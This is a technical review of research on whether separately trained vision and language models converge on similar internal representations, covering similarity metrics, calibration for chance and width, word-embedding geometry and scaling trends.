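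Training methods also had an effect. Some Orb V3 models are trained with a penalty that encourages their predictions to respond correctly when a structure is rotated. Their representations were strongly similar to those of architectures with that symmetry built in, while the representations of Orb V3 models trained without the penalty were only weakly similar to them. Changing the training objective can therefore affect a representation much as changing the architecture does.

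Other results in the same paper favour shared causes. Models that read molecules as strings of text resembled models that use the atoms' positions in space, and their similarity exceeded the best scores between vision and language models. The shared-cause argument predicts this, because the strings contain most of the relevant information about these small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models with more accurate energy predictions were closer to the best model, UMA Medium. But UMA's training data included OMat24, the test dataset, so training on OMat24 could have made other models both more accurate and more similar to UMA.

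### Predictions for identical architectures and different modes

The results make different predictions about two networks with the same architecture whose training data have different modes.

| Result | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Deep linear theorem, only the inputs differ | Perfect match on paired inputs |
| Deep linear theorem, the labels differ too | Imperfect match, even with unlimited training |
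| Random language models | High similarity before training, less afterwards |
| Scientific models, familiar inputs | Less alike than different architectures trained on the same data |
| Scientific models, unfamiliar inputs | More alike than different architectures trained on the same data |

The theorem's perfect match requires each network to receive inputs in its own format. The second network in the earlier example trained on photographs with magnified contrast. If it received the original photographs instead, its CKA with the first network would be 0.91.

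The theorem and the scientific results are compatible, because the materials datasets differ in their labels as well as their inputs. OMat24 and MPTrj contain energies calculated with different simulation settings, and the theorem predicts that a change in labels can separate networks even when a change in inputs wouldn't. The comparison of eSEN models therefore shows that training data matter, but not whether the inputs or the labels caused the difference. An experiment that altered the modes of the inputs while keeping the labels fixed, and then altered both, would distinguish the two effects.

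## Whether data statistics fix the directions that models learn

The three explanations for convergence disagree about why two models would learn the same directions. If the statistics of the data determine those directions, models with different designs should learn the same ones whenever their data have the same statistics. The clearest evidence for this comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it.

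### A circle of months

Language models tend to represent the months of the year as a circle, with December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from counts of which words occur near each other. If P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) is the frequency with which i and j occur together, the association between them is

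M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

This association is very close to the PMI. Two words that co-occur twice as often as expected by chance have an association of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Word2vec, a standard method for making word embeddings, approximately learns the largest modes of the table of associations and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

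The derivation assumes translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. This is nearly true in English Wikipedia. The table for the twelve months then has the same form as the covariance matrix of four pixels in a ring, so its modes are waves. If C(d) is the association between months d apart, the formula for pixels in a ring also gives λ(k), the eigenvalue of the wave with k cycles per year. For k from 1 to 5, this wave gives month m the coordinates

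√(λ(k)/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12))

With k = 1, these points form a circle with one month every 30 degrees. With k = 2, the months go around the circle twice, so January and July coincide.

Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. Then λ(1) is 1.98 and λ(2) is 0.98. After the average vector is subtracted, the k = 1 circle accounts for 44% of the variance and the k = 2 circle for 22%. A plot of the two largest modes therefore shows a circle, and adding a third mode bends the circle into a saddle.

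The symmetry fixes the modes but not the eigenvalues, because any function C gives the same waves. Karkada and colleagues found that C falls roughly exponentially as months get further apart. On a long cycle with many evenly spaced words, an exponential C gives eigenvalues that eventually fall as 1/k², a power law with α = 1. A bell-shaped C would make them fall faster than any power law. So two models could learn the same directions for such words even if the data's spectrum isn't a power law.

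The argument also covers sequences that don't wrap around. Historical years form an open curve, and the largest modes for US states vary slowly across the map. The shape distorts where the symmetry fails. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them, and "May" falls out of place in the circle of months because it is also a verb.

These shapes appeared both in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. A lookup table and a transformer learned similar directions for the same words, which counts against architecture as the main cause. But Gemma's largest mode for the states reflected whether a name is one token or two ("New York" is two). Karkada and colleagues left this mode out of the comparison. CKA gives the largest mode the most weight, so two models that split names differently could have a low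 CKA score on the states even if both had learned the map.

The geometry also depends partly on training, not on the data alone. Word2vec learns one table of vectors for words and another for their contexts, and the data constrain only the product of the two, which leaves the same freedom as in the hidden layer of a linear network. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that the tables start as rotated copies of each other, and gradient descent preserves this balance.

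### The circle without the month pairs

As a test, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics that the derivation uses by setting the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

The other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" is more likely to occur near "December" than near "August", while the reverse is true of "beach". To explain the result, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year t as a hidden variable and give each word i a season tᵢ when it is most common:

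P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is known, averaging over t gives

P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry is no longer an assumption but a consequence of the shared cause.

The circle survives because its eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block stays the same size. Suppose that 1,200 words, including the months, have seasons spread evenly over the year, and that the association between two words is c times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The circle's eigenvalue is then 600c. The largest eigenvalue of the twelve-month block is only 6c, so deleting that block changes the table by about 1% of the circle's eigenvalue.

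A table with only the months and ten seasonal words restored the correct order of the months, even with the month pairs deleted, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

This result is about modes and favours the shared-cause account. The seasons affect what people write about skiing, beaches and hurricanes, so different collections of text should produce roughly the same circle even if their counts for particular word pairs differ. However, the result covers only a few unusually well-organised concepts, and most words don't have an obvious place on a circle, a line or a map.

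### From months to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to any group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If the transformations rearrange the words without changing the association table, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the simplest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations. For shifts around the calendar, the irreducible representations are the waves.

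Their main new test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists relate these chords by transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones. Averaging the entries in the association table that should be equal under these operations preserved most of the table's structure (an R² of 0.82). The theory predicts that the major chords and the minor chords each form a circle, with the same radius and in the same plane. The predicted and actual positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

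The chords also show that a symmetry determines which modes are possible but not which are most prominent. The twelve major chords, numbered by semitone, form a cycle, as the months do. Neighbouring months are closely associated, so the largest wave for months completes one period around the cycle. In the chorales, chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart tend to occur together, and the prominent wave completes five periods, which arranges the chords in the circle of fifths. The ranking of modes depends on the data, so it could differ between two collections of music with the same symmetry.

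Storan and colleagues found the same arrangement in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because they calculated the prediction from the model's own activations and chose a layer where the structure was strong.

For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky, so the modes come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. The symmetry fixes each block but not the directions within it. Storan and colleagues report these blocks, in the expected order, in five of the seven language models they examined. Positions derived from word associations in just four astronomy books also roughly matched the objects' actual positions in the sky, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

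### Separate samples and noisy labels

Symmetries describe the statistics of a whole language, but each model learns from a finite and noisy sample. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculate how much this matters for two-layer linear networks. Each network receives its own n examples with d uncorrelated Gaussian features. The labels come from one fixed linear rule, plus independent noise. When training starts from small weights, the hidden layer learns essentially one direction, an estimate of that rule.

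Let q = n/d be the number of examples per feature, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance that the rule contributes to the labels divided by the variance of the noise. The correlation between the two networks' directions is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(q − 1)) for q > 1

ρ = qS / (S + 1/(1 − q)) for q < 1

| Examples per feature | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
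| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always increases agreement, but more data can reduce it. When S = 5, agreement rises to about 0.42 at q = 0.7 and then falls to zero at q = 1, where each network has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including the noise. Some eigenvalues of its sample are close to zero, and fitting the noise along those modes requires very large weights, which overwhelm the rule the networks share.

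The formula holds without the theorem's assumption that the two samples have the same modes. That assumption fails for independent samples of uncorrelated noise, because their modes point in random directions. If q is above 1, each sample covers every direction, so both networks learn the whole rule plus independent errors. If q is below 1, each network learns only the part of the rule that lies in the directions its sample spans. Two random samples share a fraction q of these directions on average, which accounts for the factor q in the second formula.

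The inputs have a flat spectrum, with α = −1 and no preferred modes, yet the agreement approaches 1 with enough data. Two networks can therefore converge without a power law if they learn the same rule. The eigenvalues still affect how fast they converge. For a large sample size n, the variance of the error in a network's weight along mode i is proportional to 1/(nλᵢ). If the inputs had a power-law spectrum with α = 1/4, quadrupling the sample would let the two networks agree on the weights of about three times as many modes.

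Experiments on nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern. Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with up to 25,000 images each, and randomized some of the labels. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicted distances in the other. Agreement was lower with more random labels and dipped near the point where the networks were barely able to fit their training sets. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights, which probably made them more alike than fully independent networks would be.

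Agreement between networks was also a poor predictor of their accuracy. In the linear case with q above 1, the error on new examples depends on the noise but not on the strength of the signal, so pairs of networks could be equally accurate but differ in how closely their representations matched.

### From pairwise statistics to objects

The word-embedding theory uses only pairwise statistics, while a language model can learn much more complicated patterns. One reason the theory might still apply is that networks learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested networks on artificial data that matched the training set only in low-order statistics, such as means and covariances. Networks did well on such data early in training but lost this ability later. Karkada and colleagues cite three later studies that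 found that language models similarly learned correlations between a few tokens before more complicated ones.

This evidence shows when networks learn second-order statistics, but it doesn't separate the eigenvalues from the modes. It also doesn't show how much of the early structure remains. The example of the months suggests that some of it remains, but the loss of performance on simplified data shows that fully trained networks come to depend on higher-order patterns.

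In vision, higher-order structure matters even when the training images are artificial. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad et al., 2021) trained vision models on images from random processes. Some images matched the power spectrum of photographs, while others consisted of random overlapping shapes or came from untrained image generators. The models learned useful features from images that looked nothing like photographs, but only if those images shared certain structural properties with real ones. The experiments measured performance and did not test whether separate models learned the same features.

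*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* looks directly at what separate models share. Mahner, Roth and their co-authors gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they made a table S of the similarities between photographs and approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a score, and a dimension might have high scores for animals or for red things. The researchers matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its matches, after a correction for chance.

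The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed only to 0.84, so the highest score was about two-thirds of the practical maximum. Human raters judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected the meaning of the images, sometimes combined with their appearance, but they found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. Raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero, so this evidence concerns higher-order structure that models learn.

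It also offers a rough test of whether models agree mainly on the directions with the most variance. The researchers measured how much removing each dimension worsened the approximation of S. This measure of importance had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions). If models mainly shared their largest modes, the correlation should be clearly positive. The test is indirect, because these dimensions are not modes and a 50-column approximation leaves out the smallest details, but the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the power-law argument.

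### What did not explain the universal dimensions

The researchers then averaged the scores within each model and compared models that differed mainly in one respect. Neither a model's number of parameters nor its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, predicted its universality. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet. Models trained on a much larger version of ImageNet scored about the same as those trained on the standard one, and seven CLIP models trained on different web datasets had very similar scores.

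Two exceptions suggest that the task and the data matter when they differ enough. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those that learned to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, while those that learned tasks such as removing noise had the least. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with at least 0.102 for networks trained on varied objects. The larger ImageNet and the web collections all contain varied photographs of the same world, so swapping one for another is a weak test of whether data matter. Some of the groups were also too small to rule out substantial effects, including one comparison of training objectives with only nine models.

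The researchers suggest that the most universal dimensions may reflect properties of the visual world itself. Models with higher universality better predicted neural activity in macaque visual cortex and people's judgments of which objects are alike (with correlations of about 0.75). Training nine models to match human judgments also raised the universality of eight of them. These results fit the shared-cause account, but people also chose the photographs and the labels, so some of the agreement could come from human interests.

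### Separating the exponent from the modes

None of these studies varies the exponent and the modes separately. An experiment could do this by computing the 3,072 modes of CIFAR-10, then stretching or shrinking every image along each mode to give the dataset a chosen spectrum without changing the modes. One series of datasets would have power laws with α from 0 to 0.5, roughly the range that Levi and Oz found in natural images. A second series would keep α at 1/4 but exchange variance between modes, for example between modes 1 to 10 and modes 101 to 110.

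Rotating the images would be a less useful way to change the modes, because a fully connected network trained and tested on rotated images would group them as before. For a convolutional network, rotation would destroy the local patterns that its filters detect, so it would also change how well the architecture suits the data.

The experimenters would train several networks on each dataset, with different architectures and separate samples, and compare them on the same test scenes. Each network would see those scenes in the format of its own training data. As a baseline, networks that only copied their inputs would have a CKA of about 0.95 for two datasets with the same modes but α of 0 and 0.5, and only about 0.03 after the swap. The accounts then make different predictions about networks trained on different datasets.

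| Account | Exponents differ, modes fixed | Largest modes differ, exponent fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The spectrum alone produces agreement | Falls as the exponents move apart | Stays high |
| Models share the modes with most variance | Stays high | Falls |
| Shared causes produce agreement | Stays high | Stays high if the networks learn the scenes' contents |
| Architecture and training produce agreement | High only for similar designs | High only for similar designs |

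If the models predicted fixed object labels, only the inputs would change between datasets, while reconstruction would change the targets as well. For reconstruction, the experimenters could also use Gaussian images with the same covariance matrices to show how much of the agreement depends on higher-order structure.

The range of exponents has to stay narrow because changing α from 1/4 to 0 multiplies the variance of the thousandth mode by 5.6 relative to the first, and amplifies any camera noise in that mode by the same factor.

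## Whether agreement between models grows with scale

If scaling makes models converge, representations should be more similar among larger models than among smaller ones. Huh and colleagues reported such a trend for vision and language models in 2024. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether it is real, partly because some similarity scores rise with model size regardless of what the models have learned.

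### How width and depth inflate similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide models can have a high CKA even if their representations are unrelated. With n test inputs, two unrelated dimensions still have a small accidental correlation, whose square averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up these squares over every pairing of a dimension in one model with a dimension in the other, so the accidents accumulate as models get wider. If both models have d uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, the expected CKA is about

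d/(n + d)

The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width. The next table uses 1,024 inputs and k = 10, as in the 2024 comparison of images and text, and covers roughly the same range of widths.

| Width of both models | CKA by chance | Neighbour score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The size of this effect depends on the spectrum. Modes with little variance contribute little to CKA, so when the variances are unequal, d becomes the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². For 8,192 modes with α = 1/4, that is only 13, and the chance score is about 0.01. A power law this steep would almost remove the problem. Correcting for chance greatly changed the results for real models, which suggests that at least some of their layers have much flatter spectra.

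Depth can also inflate agreement scores. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers, and two 100-layer models have 10,000. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average with 100 pairs and about 3.9 with 10,000. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with size even if the models' representations don't converge.

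### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by running the same procedure on data with no real relationship:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole search, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Do this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that about 5% of the results exceed.
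4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The second step has to include the search over layers, because in tests on random numbers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families Huh and colleagues had used. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation fits another after a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours,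 and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to share neighbours without sharing the distances to them.

"Largely disappears" is a fair description of the global trend, but "disappears" would be too strong because a correlation of 0.45 remains. A flat CKA trend is only weak evidence against the power-law argument, because that argument predicts little growth in CKA and a clearer rise in the neighbour score, as in this test.

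The same pattern appeared with video encoders, but only the two larger ones showed a clear rise in the neighbour score as the language models improved. The small encoders seemed to limit agreement no matter how good the language model was. A flat trend can therefore mean that the model held fixed is too weak.

### From a thousand test items to fifteen million

A set of 1,024 photographs contains few close matches, so two models may pick the same neighbours only because nothing better is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, keeping the 1,024 queries fixed while adding candidate neighbours.

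| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times chance, which is below one in a million, but two identical representations would score 1 regardless of the number of candidates. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove.

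For example, in a set of millions of photographs, the vision model's closest match for a photograph of a car may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. With few candidates, the closest match in both models would be whatever other car was in the set.

The harder test doesn't fully explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenLLaMA on up to a million candidates, the score for the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and for two sizes of DINOv2 it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores for images and text also fell with other models, when layers were chosen again at each scale, and with captions of about 500 words written by a Gemini model.

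Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the candidates. The original test also used about 1%, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024 candidates. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that remains after calibration is really agreement on broad categories.

Whether stronger models agree more depends on the same choice. With a million candidates, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when the comparison used 10 neighbours, but they did when it used 10,000. This is a problem for the power-law argument, because small modes decide which of many similar inputs is nearest. If larger models shared more of these modes across images and text, the trend should also appear with 10 neighbours.

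### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 trend holds for later models. They measured 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues had used. They then extended the line to models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of those earlier models, on at least one benchmark.

They judged the line by its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average every time. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line predicted worse than the average did. The newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. Excluding models with further training in instruction-following or reasoning didn't change this, and neither did using larger versions of DINOv2.

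When Koepke and colleagues measured language models by text prediction (Wikitext) or common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag), the trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.49 and 0.30 respectively. A model can become much better at mathematics without representing captions differently, so text prediction may be a fairer measure than mathematics. But many recent models score close to the maximum on these two tests, which makes it hard to measure a trend among them. Koepke and colleagues left the joint scaling of vision and language models to future work, so the plateau could come from the vision models.

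In tests with about a thousand items, agreement between text and video representations rose slightly as language models improved, while agreement between text and audio stayed flat. The audio captions were short, which may have limited agreement.

### Which modes images and text share

The most direct evidence about modes comes from Koepke and colleagues, who used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with long captions. They kept only the largest j modes of both models' representations and compared them using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Every pair counts equally, so small modes matter more than they do in CKA.

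Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at 0.75 with three modes, then fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. CKA hardly changed as modes were added, because the three largest made up 80% of its weight. Those three modes held 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other. In a spectrum of 768 modes where the i-th mode's variance is proportional to 1/i, the top three would hold 25% of the variance and 83% of the CKA weight. Across twelve language models, agreement peaked at three modes in 23 of 24 comparisons.

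The smaller modes carry more than noise. Adding them brought each model's distances steadily closer to those of its full representation, and reduced agreement by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models. Models of the same modality therefore share much of the fine structure that images and text organise differently.

This supports half of the power-law argument. The largest modes are the ones that vision and language models share, but learning further modes makes the two less alike in how they rank distances. Information missing from the captions explains some of the gap, since longer captions increased agreement. But the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, where agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the level between two vision models when measured by RSA, and 83–92% when measured by CKA.

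### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues measure local agreement with a neighbour score and global agreement with CKA, but the two scores also differ in how they treat distances. The neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences by adding a global score that ignores the size of distances.

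The score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. It can be built by linking the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through earlier links.

The five inputs used earlier to explain the neighbour score can serve as an example here too. Model 1 placed A to E at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, so the links in its tree are AB, BC, CD and DE. Model 2 placed them at 0, 4, 1, 10 and 6, so its links are AC, BC, BE and DE. The trees share two of their four links, BC and DE, so the score is 0.5.

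On the same 204 model pairs and 1,024 inputs, this score, like the neighbour score, generally rose with model size after calibration. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. Some of this correlation is automatic, because much of the tree describes local rather than global structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it.

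The second part of the experiment requires distances to match as well. Each shared link, or shared neighbour, now counts only

exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)|/τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance (it has nothing to do with the calibration threshold). If one length is 10% greater, the link counts 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, local agreement fell to 39% of its original level and the tree score to 35%.

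The rise with model size also became weaker, for both neighbours and trees. This is more informative than the fall in scores, which a stricter test has to produce. Larger vision and language models agree more about which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about how far apart those inputs are. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. These tests still use about 1% of the inputs as neighbours, so they don't resolve Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail.

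### Language models compared with each other

Comparing only language models removes the differences between images and text. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models on natural sentences. To compare two models, they ranked all the distances between sentences in each model, then correlated the ranks using only pairs of sentences that were close in at least one of the two.

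| Neighbourhood, as a share of all sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.10 |
| 20% | about 0.31 |
| All | about 0.53 |

The first figure, 0.10, understates local agreement because it includes any pair that is close in either model. Many of these pairs are close in one model and far apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. By a rough calculation, two unrelated models would have a correlation near −0.6 for a very small neighbourhood, so 0.10 is well above chance. A second version weights pairs smoothly by their closeness in both models and doesn't have this bias when the models are unrelated. It also showed weaker agreement among close pairs, so the broad conclusion holds.

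Sentences with similar meanings needn't have similar representations in a model. When Wu and Khosla compared only sentences with the same meaning but different wording, the correlation was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences in that experiment. It was 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different meanings.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models use their representations in the same way. A small change δ to the activations at some layer changes the final layer by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives averaged over many contexts. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a word, the word's score changes by

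u · Jδ = (Jᵀu) · δ

The vector Jᵀu is therefore the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used a version of CKA that corrects for width and compared layers at fixed relative depths, so neither kind of inflation should affect their trend.

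Average agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. The scoring vectors alone gave 0.64, so the intermediate layers add something the models share. Within families, late-layer agreement rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Nearly all of this rise was below about 1 billion parameters, and larger models showed no further growth.

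Width and depth can't easily explain this rise in a global score, but the rise is small and stops early by current standards. In self-supervised vision models such as DINOv2, word directions matched those of language models less well than in networks with random layers, and the match got worse with size. Murphy and Brostow suggest that this kind of agreement requires training that ends in words or class labels.

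### Moving a fact from one model to another

High similarity doesn't guarantee that one model can use another's representations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual prompts in *Plato's Key*, a blog post from a Stanford research group. Given "The capital of Germany is", a language model answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's activations at the word "France", rotated and uniformly rescaled them, and substituted them for the first model's activations at "Germany". The transfer worked if the answer became "Paris".

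They fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on facts about other subjects. Across 20 pairs of models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. Using the first model's own activations at "France" worked 55% of the time, while random or mismatched rotations worked at most 2.2% of the time. Ridge regression, a more flexible linear map, did significantly better in one pair and worse in 11.

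A rotation preserves every distance, so its success suggests that these models share more than lists of neighbours. Keeping only each model's 256 largest modes retained a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Much of the usable shared structure is therefore in the larger modes, but some is in the smaller ones. In the comparison of images and text, by contrast, agreement peaked at three modes.

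The test includes only facts that both models already recall, which biases it towards agreement. In another test, though, transferred activations helped models answer 18% of questions about facts they store but had failed to recall.

Cheng and colleagues don't report a trend with model size, and their individual results don't show an obvious one. Transfer into Llama-3.1-8B worked 41% of the time from Gemma-2-9B and 35% from the larger Gemma-2-27B. Their experiment shows that separately trained language models are partly compatible, but it doesn't show that scale made them compatible.

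### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare different models and count different things as agreement.

| Study | Models | What has to match | Trend with size or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Vision and language | Similarities between all inputs | Mostly disappears after calibration |
| Gröger and colleagues | Vision and language | Nearest 1% of inputs | Rises |
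| Koepke and colleagues | Vision and language | Nearest 10 in a million | None |
| *What Converges* | Vision and language | Neighbours and their distances | Flattens as the test gets stricter |
| Murphy and Brostow | Language only | Similarities between word directions | Small rise, flat above 1 billion parameters |

Wu and Khosla's finding that models agree more globally than locally is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that only local agreement grows with scale. The first is about the level of agreement and the second is about its trend, a distinction Wu and Khosla make themselves. For example, if two small models agreed at 0.05 locally and 0.50 globally, and two large ones at 0.10 and 0.50, global agreement would be higher at both sizes while only local agreement grew.

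"Local" also has no fixed meaning. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million. The growing agreement between vision and language models appears at the 1% level, but Koepke and colleagues found no growth at the 0.001% level.

The studies also measure scale differently. Murphy and Brostow counted parameters, while the comparisons of images and text mostly ranked language models by performance, which also depends on training data. Agreement doesn't always rise steadily with more data, and in Umar and Laio's linear networks it dipped. In Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, agreement depends on the choice of training pairs. They also found that, of three small image encoders, the one trained on the most samples agreed most with DINOv2 (0.407, compared with 0.315 and 0.317), though its training images may also have contributed.

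Together, the results support a limited rise in agreement between vision and language models on broad categories, and a small rise among language models below a billion parameters. They don't show steady progress towards one complete representation. Vision and language models might keep converging if both grew together, but none of these studies clearly tests this.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

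Under the power-law argument, models should also agree first on the largest modes, which for one-hot text are the most common words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) partially tested this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and compared five training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed.

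They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two tokens equal probability and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

Agreement didn't rise steadily during training.

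| Training steps | The models' predictions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nearly equal for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16–256 | Close to each token's overall frequency | Rises sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Make better use of context | Rises slowly |

The models' loss at predicting text fell throughout training, even while they were becoming less alike. Larger models converged again faster in the last phase. The smallest models hardly did, and ended training about as different from each other as they were at the start.

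Agreement between seeds fell unevenly. It levelled off at a fairly high value where the next token was common, but where the next token was rare, it fell sharply and ended lower than before training. Agreement was also higher for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Untrained models agree trivially because they give every token almost the same probability, so the lower final agreement on rare tokens means that the models had learned to make definite predictions that differed from each other.

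The advantage of common words fits the prediction that models share large modes first. The sharp divergence doesn't fit the simplest form of that prediction, in which two models add the same modes in the same order and never move apart. The early agreement is also weak evidence about modes, because matching word frequencies requires only the average of the one-hot vectors, not their covariance. Bangachev and colleagues gave a simpler explanation for their own word results, which is that models have more examples of common words, and it could apply here too.

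Fehlauer and colleagues measured models' predictions rather than their representations. Two models could disagree about the next token while still placing the same inputs near each other. A direct test of the order of modes would track how well each mode of the internal activations matches between seeds during training.
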